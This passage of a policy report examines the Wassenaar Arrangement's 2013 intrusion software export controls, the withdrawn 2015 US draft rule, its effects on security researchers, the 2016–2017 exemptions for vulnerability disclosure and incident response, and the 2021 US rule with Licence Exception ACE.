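Her application would have had poor prospects. BIS offered favourable treatment to foreign commercial partners only if they were bound by contract to an American company, and a researcher who reports a flaw unasked usually has no contract with the vendor. Since the vendor in Osaka did not yet know about the flaw, an official might also have decided that her explanation supported a zero-day capability and applied a presumption of refusal. BIS said it meant the presumption for delivery tools, but the draft applied it to all "items" in the new group, including know-how.

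BIS had a reply to the charge that it was rewarding recklessness. Anyone could send technical information to a vendor or an antivirus company without a licence if it was understood that the information would later become public. This covered the common and responsible practice of giving the vendor time to prepare a fix before publishing. If the tester had planned to present her work at a conference once the hospitals were safe, she could have told Osaka everything straight away. Mulholland's prediction that most reports to VMware would need a licence therefore seems exaggerated.

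The reply fails where the details have to stay private. Bratus gave the example of industrial control systems, whose makers and owners may be unable to repair a flaw fully, so publishing the technique would always be dangerous. Many such reports never become public. A researcher might also want to announce a flaw but withhold the method of exploiting it, and the method would then remain controlled. In both cases, the researcher could have avoided the licence by promising to publish what they had good reason to keep secret.

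BIS's other assurance was that people could freely discuss the flaw and its causes. The tester could have told the engineers in Osaka which message the software mishandled, attached the exploit and left them to work out the rest. Bratus thought this wasteful, since the tester already knew the answer. He also thought it risky, because a vendor that does not understand the general technique tends to block the one exploit it has received and leave the underlying weakness in place. He pointed to a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in which vendors had first rated some flaws as minor, then raised the rating step by step to critical as researchers explained more.

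Martin and Willis proposed a standing licence exception for anyone who reports controlled information to a manufacturer to get a flaw fixed. BIS could have adopted this without asking other governments. The exception would have removed the perverse incentive for people reporting from the United States, but it would not have helped a researcher in Poland, whose report to California is an export under Polish law. For that reason, VMware, Google and several other companies wanted to change the Wassenaar text.

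### How the draft ended

Human rights groups criticized the draft but still wanted a control. In July 2015, two weeks before comments closed, someone leaked Hacking Team's internal files, which showed customers in countries including Bahrain, Ethiopia and Sudan. In their joint comments, Anderson and the groups agreed with many of the researchers' criticisms but wrote that "these concerns do not negate the history of abuse". Privacy International also defended the purpose of the 2013 entries but warned that their wording could harm security research.

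The joint comments proposed a narrower rule. BIS would restore the exemption for retail software and issue broad licences for testing tools sold to private customers. It would control know-how only when the customer was a government or the purpose was military or police work. The groups wanted BIS to be stricter on spyware than it had proposed. They opposed favourable treatment even for allied governments, and asked for a presumption of denial wherever the customer had a record of abusing human rights. They also suggested that BIS ask for an exporter's sales material, since a company selling to intelligence agencies advertises its product differently from one selling to network administrators.

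By then most of the pressure from Congress was to abandon the rule. In December 2015, 125 members joined Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and James Langevin, a Democrat, in a letter to the National Security Advisor, Susan Rice. At the hearing the following month, McCaul called the Wassenaar language "simply unworkable".

The officials who testified to the House of Representatives hardly defended the draft. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department conceded that it had "missed the mark", though he added that most other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had applied the controls for over a year without apparent controversy. Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation to Wassenaar, said that the government had meant to control complete, operator-run systems for breaking into computers and that the industry's reaction was a surprise. The Department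 of Homeland Security wanted the agencies to re-examine the rule's merits. Wolf promised only that BIS would not make the draft final.

In a letter to industry groups on 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had proposed removing the control on know-how for developing intrusion software from the Wassenaar list (Hall 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). The trade newsletter WTTL (2016) quotes her promise not to adopt any rule on these controls without another round of public comment. She could not predict the result of the Wassenaar proposal because all 41 states then in the Arrangement had to agree.

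The letter left the controls on the tools themselves open for discussion, with talks due to start that April. Meanwhile, the United States had no control written for spyware, not even the narrow one that the human rights groups had asked for. The older encryption controls still applied to many surveillance products, but Anderson and the groups had pointed out that American surveillance equipment had reached sanctioned countries despite those controls.

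## What the controls did to security researchers

The American commenters predicted the effects of a rule that never came into force. In the European Union and Japan, the 2013 controls were already law, so people there could report what had happened. Few cases are on the public record. A hacking contest in Tokyo lost its sponsor, a British student held back part of his dissertation, and a French exploit seller limited whom it sold to.

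### A hacking contest loses its sponsor

Pwn2Own is a contest that pays researchers for breaking into phones, browsers and computers. Its longstanding sponsor was Hewlett-Packard (HP), whose Zero Day Initiative bought every flaw contestants demonstrated and immediately gave the details to the companies that could fix it. The mobile phone contest was due to take place at a conference in Tokyo in November 2015. On 2 September the organiser, Dragos Ruiu (2015), announced in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* that HP had withdrawn because of Japan's version of the Wassenaar controls.

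HP itself decided to pull its sponsorship of the contest, and neither side reported that Japan had refused it a licence. Jewel Timpe, HP's senior manager for threat research, told the security news site Threatpost that the company had consulted its legal and compliance experts. Research had to pass from the contestant to ZDI and on to the manufacturer during the event, and HP saw "no clear path" to getting licences that quickly. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes a company statement that gives the same reason.

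HP's concern was reasonable. A contestant who explains how a winning entry gets past a phone's protections may be supplying controlled know-how, even though the exploit itself needs no licence. The exclusion for published information was little help while the details had to stay private.

The cost to HP is less certain. Goodin (2015), in *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions*, reported Ruiu's claim that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the changes. Timpe would not confirm the figure, and Ruiu had just lost his sponsor.

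HP had sponsored the spring contest in Vancouver that year and planned to return in 2016, even though Canada also had the controls. Ruiu and Timpe both said Canada's rules were much clearer than Japan's, which made exploits easier to transfer. Both countries had agreed to the same international text, so at least part of the problem came from how Japan had applied or explained it.

Ruiu planned a smaller contest without HP. He would give the flaws directly to manufacturers' representatives in Japan, so that nothing had to cross a border first.

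The full contest returned to Tokyo in October 2016, before the Wassenaar states rewrote the entries. By then ZDI belonged to the Tokyo-based security company Trend Micro, and eWeek (2016) noted that this would be the first Pwn2Own without HP's money. The organisers joked in their invitation that they had taken a year off "to do some paperwork", according to a copy posted by a forum user, QuoVadis (2016), in *Presenting Mobile Pwn2Own 2016*. ZDI paid out $215,000 for attacks on an iPhone and an Android phone, according to eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016). SecurityWeek's *Nexus 6P, iPhone 6S Hacked at Mobile Pwn2Own 2016* (2016) lists two teams, one of them from the Chinese company Tencent, so the controls had not kept the event from attracting foreign researchers. In *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, Gorenc (2017) announced the next year's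 contest, with more than $500,000 in prizes.

The documented damage is therefore the loss of one year's sponsorship of one contest. The new owner may have found a way to comply, or it may have accepted a risk that HP would not.

### A dissertation with pages missing

Grant Willcox, an ethical hacking student at Northumbria University in Newcastle, tested EMET for his dissertation. EMET was a free Microsoft toolkit that made flaws in Windows programs harder to exploit. Willcox wrote one exploit that got past all of its protections and two that got past most of them. When he published the dissertation in the summer of 2015, he left out the exploits and several pages describing them.

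Willcox cited the EU's version of the controls, which had been in force in Britain for about six months, as one of his reasons for withholding the exploits. But the university's ethics board had already ruled out public release. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) quotes the board's concern that publication "would be too risky for the University" if someone used the exploits to attack a company. Willcox told Threatpost that he could have lost his degree by publishing anyway.

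His second choice was to share the exploits privately with responsible researchers and companies, but he concluded that export law required him to get a licence before sending them to anyone outside the United Kingdom. That ruled out foreign specialists who knew EMET well and could have commented on his work. He decided to offer the code only to British security consultancies that could show they would use it to improve security.

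Willcox seems to have misread at least one part of the law. He wrote that the controls prevented him from releasing the exploits publicly, but the publication exclusion would have allowed it. The passage that worried him most, about changing a program's execution path, defines intrusion software but does not control it. The missing explanations were a more serious problem, since they could count as controlled know-how.

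He had little help working this out. He did the legal research himself and took it to his supervisor and the ethics board. When he asked HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, it referred him to the business department without answering his question. Privacy International had pointed out that British exporters could ask officials to classify a product based partly on what its makers had designed it for, but companies were more likely than undergraduates to know about this procedure.

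Willcox said that the university might have refused to let him publish even if the rules had been clearer. His case is therefore good evidence that the controls stopped him from consulting colleagues abroad, but much weaker evidence that they kept his exploits from the public.

### Vupen, and the search for other cases

Vupen, the French company Wolf had named as a target of the controls, also changed its business. James Gannon, director of the security firm Cyber Invasion, wrote in 2015 that Vupen had announced it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries. It later closed or stopped using most of its public websites and social media accounts. Threatpost reported that in November 2014 Vupen had also announced plans to leave France for Singapore, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

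In May 2015 Vupen's founders filed papers to close the company. They then set up a new exploit business, Zerodium, in the United States, which had no controls on intrusion software in force at the time. It is unclear whether the French controls drove them out, because an exploit company had other reasons to be near American customers.

Gannon counts Vupen as a security research firm that the controls harmed. That description is generous, because Vupen sold exploits to governments, which generally want the flaws behind the exploits they buy to stay unpatched. If the controls did make Vupen turn away some customers, they worked roughly as intended.

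Other reports describe worry more than disruption. Before the March 2015 Pwn2Own contest in Vancouver, the organisers told entrants to check their national laws and take legal advice. Neither The Register nor Threatpost names anyone who stayed away as a result. A bug hunter in Germany, writing on the blog RCE Security, feared that the controls would end international bug bounties. He noticed that he could avoid needing a licence by publishing a flaw straight away, but companies pay only researchers who report to them first. He did not mention delaying or abandoning any report.

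No prosecution of a researcher under the intrusion software entries appears in press coverage of these cases or in published summaries of later research on researchers' legal troubles. Some researchers also feared that governments would use the controls without going to court. For example, an intelligence service could remind a researcher of past unlicensed exports and then ask for help. Such conversations would probably stay private, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they were rare.

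### The British guidance of 2015

In August 2015, weeks after Willcox's case reached the press, Britain's Export Control Organisation published guidance on the new entries. According to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, officials wrote that they did not mean to inhibit security research or information sharing. They kept the exemption for mass-market software, which the US draft had dropped.

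But Tom Cross, chief technology officer of a security start-up, told iTnews that companies would need a licence to send other penetration-testing tools even to their own offices abroad. The guidance also covered research that explained how to defeat a protection and make the machine run instructions from outside. Many researchers had feared this broad reading of the know-how entry, and it came from a government that had helped to write the entry.

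Researchers often prove that they control a machine by making it open the calculator, which is harmless and easy to see. Officials issued guidance that treated a description of an exploit as probably exempt if opening the calculator was the only result it described. Cross objected that opening the calculator this way still means running instructions from outside, and that no clear line separates it from malicious code. He was right about the technology, since taking control is the hard part and an attacker can easily replace the calculator with something worse. Still, researchers who wanted to avoid needing a licence could now simply write up an exploit with the calculator as its only result.

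Those who did need a licence could expect to wait weeks, because the Export Control Organisation aimed to decide most applications within 20 days and 99 percent within 60. A company selling equipment to a foreign government could plan around this delay, but if the tester in the invented case had worked in Leeds, the hospitals would have remained vulnerable in the meantime. A contest like Pwn2Own could not have run on that schedule.

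The guidance was not legally binding and told exporters to get legal advice. Universities passed it on. The University of Cambridge (2015), for example, sent its researchers a link and a contact name in September. A year later a British government blog post, *Exporting software and technical information* (2016), was still explaining to small firms and academics that they might be exporters. One of its examples was a small company that shares software designed to modify users' data and avoid detection by monitoring tools.

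### What researchers said in surveys and interviews

Several studies of security researchers' legal fears cover far more people than the individual cases do, but they provide little evidence about export control because they mostly dealt with legal trouble in general or with other laws.

The largest survey was for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was trying to improve vulnerability disclosure. CyberScoop reports that 414 researchers took part, 210 of them in the United States and the rest in 50 other countries. About half worked independently. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor to disclose a flaw. This figure covers legal action of any kind, and researchers dealing with a vendor are likely to think of legal threats from the vendor before they think of export controls.

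Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* linked the survey results to the previous year's dispute over the Wassenaar rules. The NTIA was more cautious, concluding that fear of legal action was not a barrier in itself, though it might change how researchers chose to disclose a flaw. Ninety-two percent of respondents said they generally coordinated disclosure with others.

Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, took more care not to lead their respondents. They asked 110 researchers whether various obstacles had ever made them decide against studying a product, and listed legal concerns alongside four unrelated reasons, such as a lack of computing equipment. Thirty-eight percent said legal concerns had deterred them. Twenty-two percent had received legal threats, and two people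 had been defendants in court.

These numbers probably overstate how common the problem was, because only 8 percent of the people invited completed the survey, and those who had experienced the problem had more reason to reply. The survey also had no question on export control. Its examples of legal action were lawsuits and cease-and-desist letters, which come from companies, whereas a government enforces export law.

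The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them academics. The interviewers asked a few initial subjects to suggest others, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. This is a sensible way to reach a wary community, but it cannot show how widespread a fear is. The most prominent laws in the centre's summary, which Schneier (2018) reproduces in *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research*, are the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts getting around copy protection, and especially the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law. Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reports that the centre was concerned mainly with liability under US law, so it was unlikely to learn much about controls that the United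 States had not adopted.

A more recent study included Britain, where the controls had applied for about a decade. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who had supported researchers in legal difficulty. The interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post on the blog of disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers. Some participants had abandoned projects or withdrawn talks. Others kept the flaws they found to themselves, and three of these said someone had offered them "life-changing money" for their collections.

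*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, ranks the sources of legal risk by how often researchers mentioned them. Contract law came first by a wide margin, because many products' terms of service forbid the tests researchers need to run. The CFAA, the DMCA, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud followed, in that order. Export control is not among the six. Some participants may still have mentioned it, but less often than these, and most of the interviews took place years after the states had fixed the text of the controls. But if the controls had seriously disrupted British research before then, they would probably feature more prominently in a study that covered three decades of incidents.

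### Why the damage is hard to measure

A researcher may consider studying a medical device, read something alarming about export law and choose another project without leaving any record of the decision. Even finished work can go unreported. One person told Gamero-Garrido and colleagues about destroying their own notes, and another said they had "sat on a vuln for a decade".

Several laws can also discourage the same piece of work. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's (2020) guide to researchers' legal risks covers hacking, copyright, privacy, contract and trade secret law as well as export controls on encryption. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues point out that even the researcher may not know which of several reasons was decisive. In their own results, a quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action over their research also said that legal concerns had led them to avoid a target,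 which is a sign of this uncertainty.

Much of the testimony comes from people who wanted the controls changed. Ruiu needed a new sponsor, Cross worked for a security company, and Gannon was urging readers to comment on the US draft. They may well have been sincere, but HP's decision is stronger evidence than their opinions because HP gave up something it valued. Still, the decision shows only what HP's lawyers believed about Japanese law. Willcox's case shows that mistaken beliefs about the controls could also influence research. Whether the rule is to blame for a misunderstanding depends partly on how confusing it was.

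Licence statistics could provide harder evidence if they separated security researchers from spyware companies. Amnesty International's *New EU Dual Use Regulation agreement ‘a missed opportunity’ to stop exports* (2021) cites a European Commission count of 285 licences approved and 34 refused for surveillance technology in 2017, but that count combines the two groups. It also has no figures for individual countries, so Britain's share is unknown.

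Even so, 319 decisions across the whole EU is far fewer than the thousands of licences that Google alone had expected to need under the US draft. This may be partly because the European rules were narrower than the American draft and most transfers between EU countries need no licence. Researchers may also have taken the drafters' assurances at face value and sent their reports without applying, and some may have stopped sending reports. The licence count would be low in each case, so it doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

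### Where the controls applied and where they did not

The EU, Britain and Japan had the controls from about 2015, while the United States had none until 2022. If the controls had severely damaged research, it should have visibly suffered in the first three but not in the United States. There is no sign of a difference that large. The loudest complaints came from the United States, where the rule was only a draft, and the Tokyo contest returned within a year, while the original wording still applied.

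This comparison is still a poor experiment. The CFAA and the DMCA were strong deterrents in the United States, which could hide a difference between the two groups. Security research also crosses borders, so a European rule can affect Americans. HP was an American company when it left the Tokyo contest, and a vendor in California loses a report if a researcher in Warsaw decides not to send it. A mild experience in Europe also doesn't prove that the stricter US draft would have been harmless.

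Nobody appears to have compared how many flaws researchers in each group reported to foreign vendors before and after 2015, which would be a better test. The available evidence is enough to reject the most dramatic claims, such as the security researcher Robert Graham's statement, quoted by Gannon, that the arrangement came close to "outlawing security research". It doesn't rule out a smaller loss, particularly of private exchanges between researchers in different countries, which outsiders couldn't have observed.

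### Who bore the cost

Large companies could pay for legal advice, but this did not always allow them to continue their work. HP's legal review led it to withdraw from Pwn2Own, though it could absorb the expense and return to Vancouver the next spring. The contestants had more to lose, because the contest offered hundreds of thousands of dollars in prizes and could provide a large part of a small team's income for the year.

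Small firms faced the same rules without specialist staff. Gannon argued that many independent researchers would be unable to comply because they had no legal or compliance department. This was a prediction, and he gave no example of anyone who had stopped work for this reason. But his underlying point is hard to dispute, because deciding whether an explanation of an exploit counts as controlled know-how takes roughly the same legal work whether the exporter has five employees or fifty thousand.

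Belonging to an institution can help researchers. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had researchers ask companies for permission to test their products. Academics obtained it in 13 of 33 cases and independent researchers in 2 of 20. This does not show that academics would find export licences easier to get, because the experiment concerned permission from companies. But a university can also provide lawyers and an export control office.

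But a university has its own interests to protect. Willcox's ethics board worried about the risk to Northumbria, although it was his degree that was in danger. A participant in Park and Thomas's study warned that institutional lawyers "are there to protect the university". Researchers in that study who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry.

The controls' effect on independent researchers is the hardest to assess. Someone who works alone may never hear of the controls and carry on as before, or may hear a garbled account of them and abandon a report that was legal. An independent researcher who decides not to email a vendor makes no announcement, whereas HP's withdrawal made the news because HP was famous and had a contest to cancel.

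## The renegotiation of 2016 and 2017, and the US rule of 2021

The United States had to persuade all 40 other Wassenaar members to remove the control on know-how for developing intrusion software from the list, as Pritzker had proposed. Most had already written the 2013 wording into their own law without much complaint from industry, so they had little reason to drop any of it.

The reaction to the 2015 draft had surprised American officials, and this time they brought two security practitioners into the negotiations, neither of whom represented a government department. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, specialised in vulnerability disclosure. Iain Mulholland was the VMware witness who had told Congress about the flaw reported from Poland. In an opinion piece for The Hill, *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, Moussouris writes that they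 attended the meetings of technical experts from June 2016 and helped to clarify the wording so that it would not disrupt the work of defenders.

The first attempt mostly failed, and the states left the know-how control in place at their plenary in Vienna in December 2016. *The export control regimes*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook by Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues, attributes this to opposition from other members but does not name them. In *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*, Abdollah (2016) reports that Moussouris called the result a "bummer" but added that precise language takes time.

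The states did agree to one change, which narrowed the entries for tools to software that commands malware. The Wassenaar Arrangement's record shows that the 2016 plenary amended the two entries, and officials were already presenting the new wording in July 2017. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) dates the change to December 2017, and BIS also groups it with that year's results, but both seem to be a year late.

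The incoming Trump administration would decide whether to try again. Langevin said he was deeply disappointed and hoped it would, and members of both parties in the House and Senate also pressed for another attempt. The United States returned with new proposals, and on 6 and 7 December 2017 the plenary agreed to exempt software updates, vulnerability disclosure and cyber attack response.

The consensus rule helps to explain why the second attempt succeeded. Any one government could block the deletion of the know-how control. An exemption was much easier for such a government to accept, because the control stayed on the list and the government gave up only cases that it might never have meant to catch. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a briefing given in July 2017 by John King, a British export official, lists "bug bounty reports" among the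 items not controlled, five months before the states wrote any exemption for them. Britain had interpreted the entry more broadly in its 2015 guidance, but by the time of the briefing an exemption can't have seemed much of a concession.

Consensus also had an advantage for researchers. An amendment to the common list, unlike an American licence exception, could protect people in other member states who reported flaws, once those states had updated their own rules.

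### The old and new wording

| Entry | 2013 wording | Amended wording | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 (tools) | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software | 2016 |
| 4.D.4 (updates) | No exemption | Exempts software made only to provide updates, if the owner or administrator authorises them and the result is neither intrusion software nor a listed tool | 2017 |
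| 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c (know-how) | No exemption for reporting flaws | Exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response | 2017 |

Security specialists use "command and control" to mean directing malware remotely once it has infected a machine. The older wording covered more, including the malware sandboxes that Bratus had worried about, which communicate with captured malware. A sandbox doesn't normally direct the malware, so the new wording should exclude it.

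The change did not exempt commercial penetration-testing software, which is designed to deliver and direct intrusion software. King's briefing lists it as an example of a controlled item, alongside malware toolkits for the police. Open-source testing tools stayed exempt.

The states still did not list intrusion software itself. King explained that every specimen is different and that listing it would make any infected computer a potential export violation. A traveller could have broken the law by carrying an infected laptop.

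The two exemptions for know-how cover vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. The purpose must be to resolve the flaw. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Neither definition limits how technical or dangerous the information may be.

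Another note preserves each government's right to check that exporters are complying. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the states included it because of the "end-use nature" of the exemptions. An official can't tell from a document alone whether someone sent it to get a flaw fixed, so the official may need to ask.

### The report and the updater

The amendments changed the result for two of the five test items, the written report and the automatic updater.

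Under the 2013 wording, the tester in Denver could send her exploit to the company in Osaka but might have needed a licence to explain how it gets around ASLR and takes over the machine. The explanation now counts as vulnerability disclosure, because the company is responsible for the appointment software and she wants it fixed. She can also keep the details private. The American draft of 2015 would have let her avoid a licence by publishing the technique or planning to, but she no longer has that incentive to publish.

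The same exemption would probably have resolved HP's concern in Tokyo. The Zero Day Initiative passed every flaw straight to the manufacturer, which seems to count as coordinating a repair. In its guidance on the later US rule, BIS also includes bug bounty organisers among those who can receive information about flaws.

The changes also helped suppliers of software updates. Hot-patching software had been the difficult case because it could have counted as a tool for delivering intrusion software. It now falls outside 4.D.4 if it only provides updates, the machine's administrator has authorised them, and the patched program is harmless.

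The note applies to the software entry, 4.D.4, but 4.A.5 has no equivalent, so a company that sells its patching system as equipment can't rely on it. A program that sends out updates and also does other jobs on the machine may not be "limited to" updating. The maker of a listed penetration-testing product can't use the note to update that product, because the result would still be a listed tool.

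### What the exemptions leave out

The new text got little attention. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reported that the negotiators had acted "without much fanfare". Those who noticed were mostly pleased. Moussouris called it a victory "not of perfection, but of progress", and the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, praised it. Inside U.S. Trade's *Revisions to Wassenaar cyber export-control agreement gain industry support* reported that technology companies applauded the changes and asked for more.

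The states attached the exemptions only to the two know-how entries, but some people who praised them wrote as if they also covered software. Moussouris's main example was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals direct together. She wrote that the old wording would have required licences for defenders sharing "command and control software" while they took one down, and that they could now worry less. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the news for the same reason. Bauer and colleagues also describe the exemptions as covering software. An investigator who seizes a botnet's control program can send a foreign colleague an analysis of how it works, but may still need a licence under 4.D.4 to send the program itself unless it is already public.

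States have since widened at least one of the definitions. The schedule of military items in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines incident response as exchanging information "or software". The wider definition helps the investigator only if the exemption also applies to the entry for tools.

The amended wording leaves a bigger gap for researchers who share techniques with one another. Grant Willcox, the Newcastle student, wanted foreign specialists to comment on his exploits for Microsoft's EMET toolkit. Under the amended wording he could explain everything to Microsoft, which could fix the product. His explanation to an academic in another country would still count as controlled know-how, because the academic isn't responsible for fixing anything. BIS confirms in its guidance that the exemptions do not cover general research exchanges with people who have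 no part in the repair. Researchers who intend to publish may qualify for a separate exemption for fundamental research, but those who can't publish, perhaps because of a nondisclosure agreement, do not.

BIS exempts training courses that a university or company offers to the public. Private training can also be exempt if its purpose is to find and repair flaws or to practise responding to an attack, but not if its purpose is to prepare a foreign organisation for offensive operations. BIS tells exporters to consider who is receiving the training, why, what they will be given and what they will do with it. Lessons on exploiting a flaw use much the same material whether the purpose is defence or attack.

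Hinck complained more generally that the states had not explained how the exemptions apply to particular kinds of item or what would happen to legitimate tools used for other purposes. They also left the definition of intrusion software unchanged, and he thought it might still be too broad.

### The American rule

The United States took almost four more years to write these controls into its own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim final rule on 21 October 2021 and asked for comments until 6 December, but had already set a start date in January 2022. It later postponed the start to 7 March, and in May it corrected and clarified the rule without changing its structure. *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) quotes the department as wanting to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices".

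In the 2021 rule, BIS dropped or reversed most of what companies had objected to in 2015, though the rule looks similar to the draft it had withdrawn. An exporter needs a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada unless an exception applies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains.

The 2021 rule drops the presumption against "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". BIS also says it would not ask a company for the technical details of an exploitable flaw, which applicants might previously have had to hand over. Its guidance settles an old doubt about exploits that deliver or direct other malicious code. If a program meets the definition of intrusion software and also works as a delivery tool, BIS treats it as intrusion software, which needs no licence under these entries. This helps researchers and could also help a spyware company whose implant installs further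 modules, although military hacking tools may fall under the separate and stricter rules for arms.

Encryption narrows the rule further. In 2015 BIS planned to take the encryption exception away from makers of hacking tools, but the 2021 rule leaves a product under the older encryption entries if it has working encryption of a kind they list. Many commercial penetration-testing products encrypt their traffic or crack passwords, so they fall under the encryption rules, which can require a licence, and not under the new entries. The new entries apply mainly to tools without such functions, to parts of their source code and to know-how.

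### Licence Exception ACE, step by step

BIS created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), for the remaining items. An exporter can work through it in four questions.

1. **What is the item?** Published software, exploits and know-how shared to get a flaw fixed need no licence under these entries, so nobody needs ACE to send them. ACE matters for unpublished tools that deliver or direct intrusion software, and for know-how outside the exemptions. It also covers the network surveillance systems listed in 2013.
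2. **Where is it going?** ACE does not apply to countries under US embargo, such as Cuba and Iran. For other destinations the exporter checks BIS's Group D, a set of lists of countries that raise concerns about national security, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles, or that are under an arms embargo.
3. **Is the recipient a government or a private party?** ACE does not cover government bodies in any Group D country, apart from a few exceptions. Private recipients are out only in countries listed for national security or an arms embargo. Even there, ACE covers banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies that want intrusion tools, and anyone who needs an item for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
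4. **Does the exporter know of any misuse?** ACE is unavailable, whoever the recipient is, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

Suppose the tester in Denver has written a private program that delivers exploits and directs them once they are inside a system. It has no encryption, so 4D004, the US version of Wassenaar's 4.D.4, covers it. A private electronics company in Taiwan asks for a copy to test its own network. Taiwan is in Group D, but only because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and the rule does not restrict private recipients on that ground. The tester has no reason to suspect misuse, so she can send the program without a licence.

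Then a Taiwanese ministry asks for the same program for the same purpose. Now Taiwan's place in Group D does matter, and she has to apply for a licence. If the request came from Taiwan's national computer emergency team, which needed the program to deal with an attack, ACE would cover it again, because BIS made an exception for such teams in Taiwan, Israel and Cyprus. The results depend heavily on the country:

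| Recipient of the program | France | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company testing its own network | No licence | No licence | Licence, unless the company is in a favoured group or needs the program for disclosure or incident response |
| Government ministry | No licence | Licence | Licence |

In 2015, Anderson and the human rights groups opposed favourable treatment even for allied governments. BIS did not adopt their position, and a French ministry can receive the program without any official reviewing the sale. The only safeguard is the fourth question, which relies on what the exporter knows.

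The distinction between government and private recipients can be hard to apply. In an example from BIS's guidance, an American specialist trains the security staff of a corporate partner in a country listed for national security concerns. ACE covers the staff, but the specialist needs a licence because the partner has also invited some government officials and technical experts who advise that government. The rule is also unclear about state hospitals. BIS's summary suggests that ACE covers medical institutions in any country not under embargo, but the 2021 text lists them only as an exception to the limits on non-government recipients. On a strict reading, a tester might need a licence for a hospital run by a Group D government.

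ACE solves several problems that companies had raised with Congress. The international security team in Microsoft's example could share its testing tool without a licence. ACE also makes deemed exports much easier. A Chinese engineer at a private firm in Denver can read controlled source code without a licence unless she is acting for her government or there is reason to expect misuse. An Iranian colleague without permanent residence would still need one.

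ACE also fills part of the gap that the Wassenaar states left for botnets. It lets an American investigator send a seized control program to a private company abroad for incident response, unless the company is in an embargoed country. Sending such programs to most government recipients in Group D countries still requires a licence. The tester could explain a flaw to a Chinese agency responsible for the affected software and send it the exploit, but she would need a licence to send the delivery tool.

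### What the rule costs and how it has worked

Law firms criticized these conditions. Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* that the rule "adds considerable complexity", and Davis Wright Tremaine expected more analysis and record-keeping. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), DLA Piper called ACE "highly fact-specific" and said it would help only a narrow subset of exports. The first criticism is fair, but the second is harder to accept because ACE covers private recipients in most of the world.

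BIS predicted 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost to exporters of $2,520. It allowed 29.6 minutes for each form at $30 an hour, and left out the time a company spends working out whether it needs a form.

The forecast of 170 applications is also a rough guess. BIS derived 120 of them from shipments under older entries, which also cover items such as optical fibre, and gave no basis for assuming that 0.03 percent of the shipments would need an application. It estimated the other 50 from total US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services, although its regulations do not control services. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be below the thousands of licences that Google alone had expected to need under the 2015 draft.

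The amendments shifted much of the test from what the code does to why someone is sending it and to whom. The 2013 wording could not distinguish attackers' tools from defenders' because they do the same things. Under the amended rules, the tester can send a document to Osaka without a licence but may need one to send the same document to a ministry in Beijing that has no part in fixing the flaw. This matches the actual risk much better, but exporters have to know the recipient and judge their intentions. It also makes the work harder for officials, who can learn little by inspecting the file.

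More than eight years passed between the listing of intrusion software and the date the American rule took effect. The delay spared American researchers the effects of the faulty wording, but it also meant that American spyware companies were not subject to the control.

Official figures are unlikely to show how much researchers rely on ACE, because exporters submit no paperwork to BIS when they use it. The best indirect evidence is Park and Thomas's interview study. Its interviews began more than two years after the American rule took effect, and export control did not rank among the main legal risks. The rule has probably not become the burden that the 2015 draft threatened to be, but the study was small and also covered much older incidents, so it could easily have missed a lesser effect.

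## European licensing and the spyware companies

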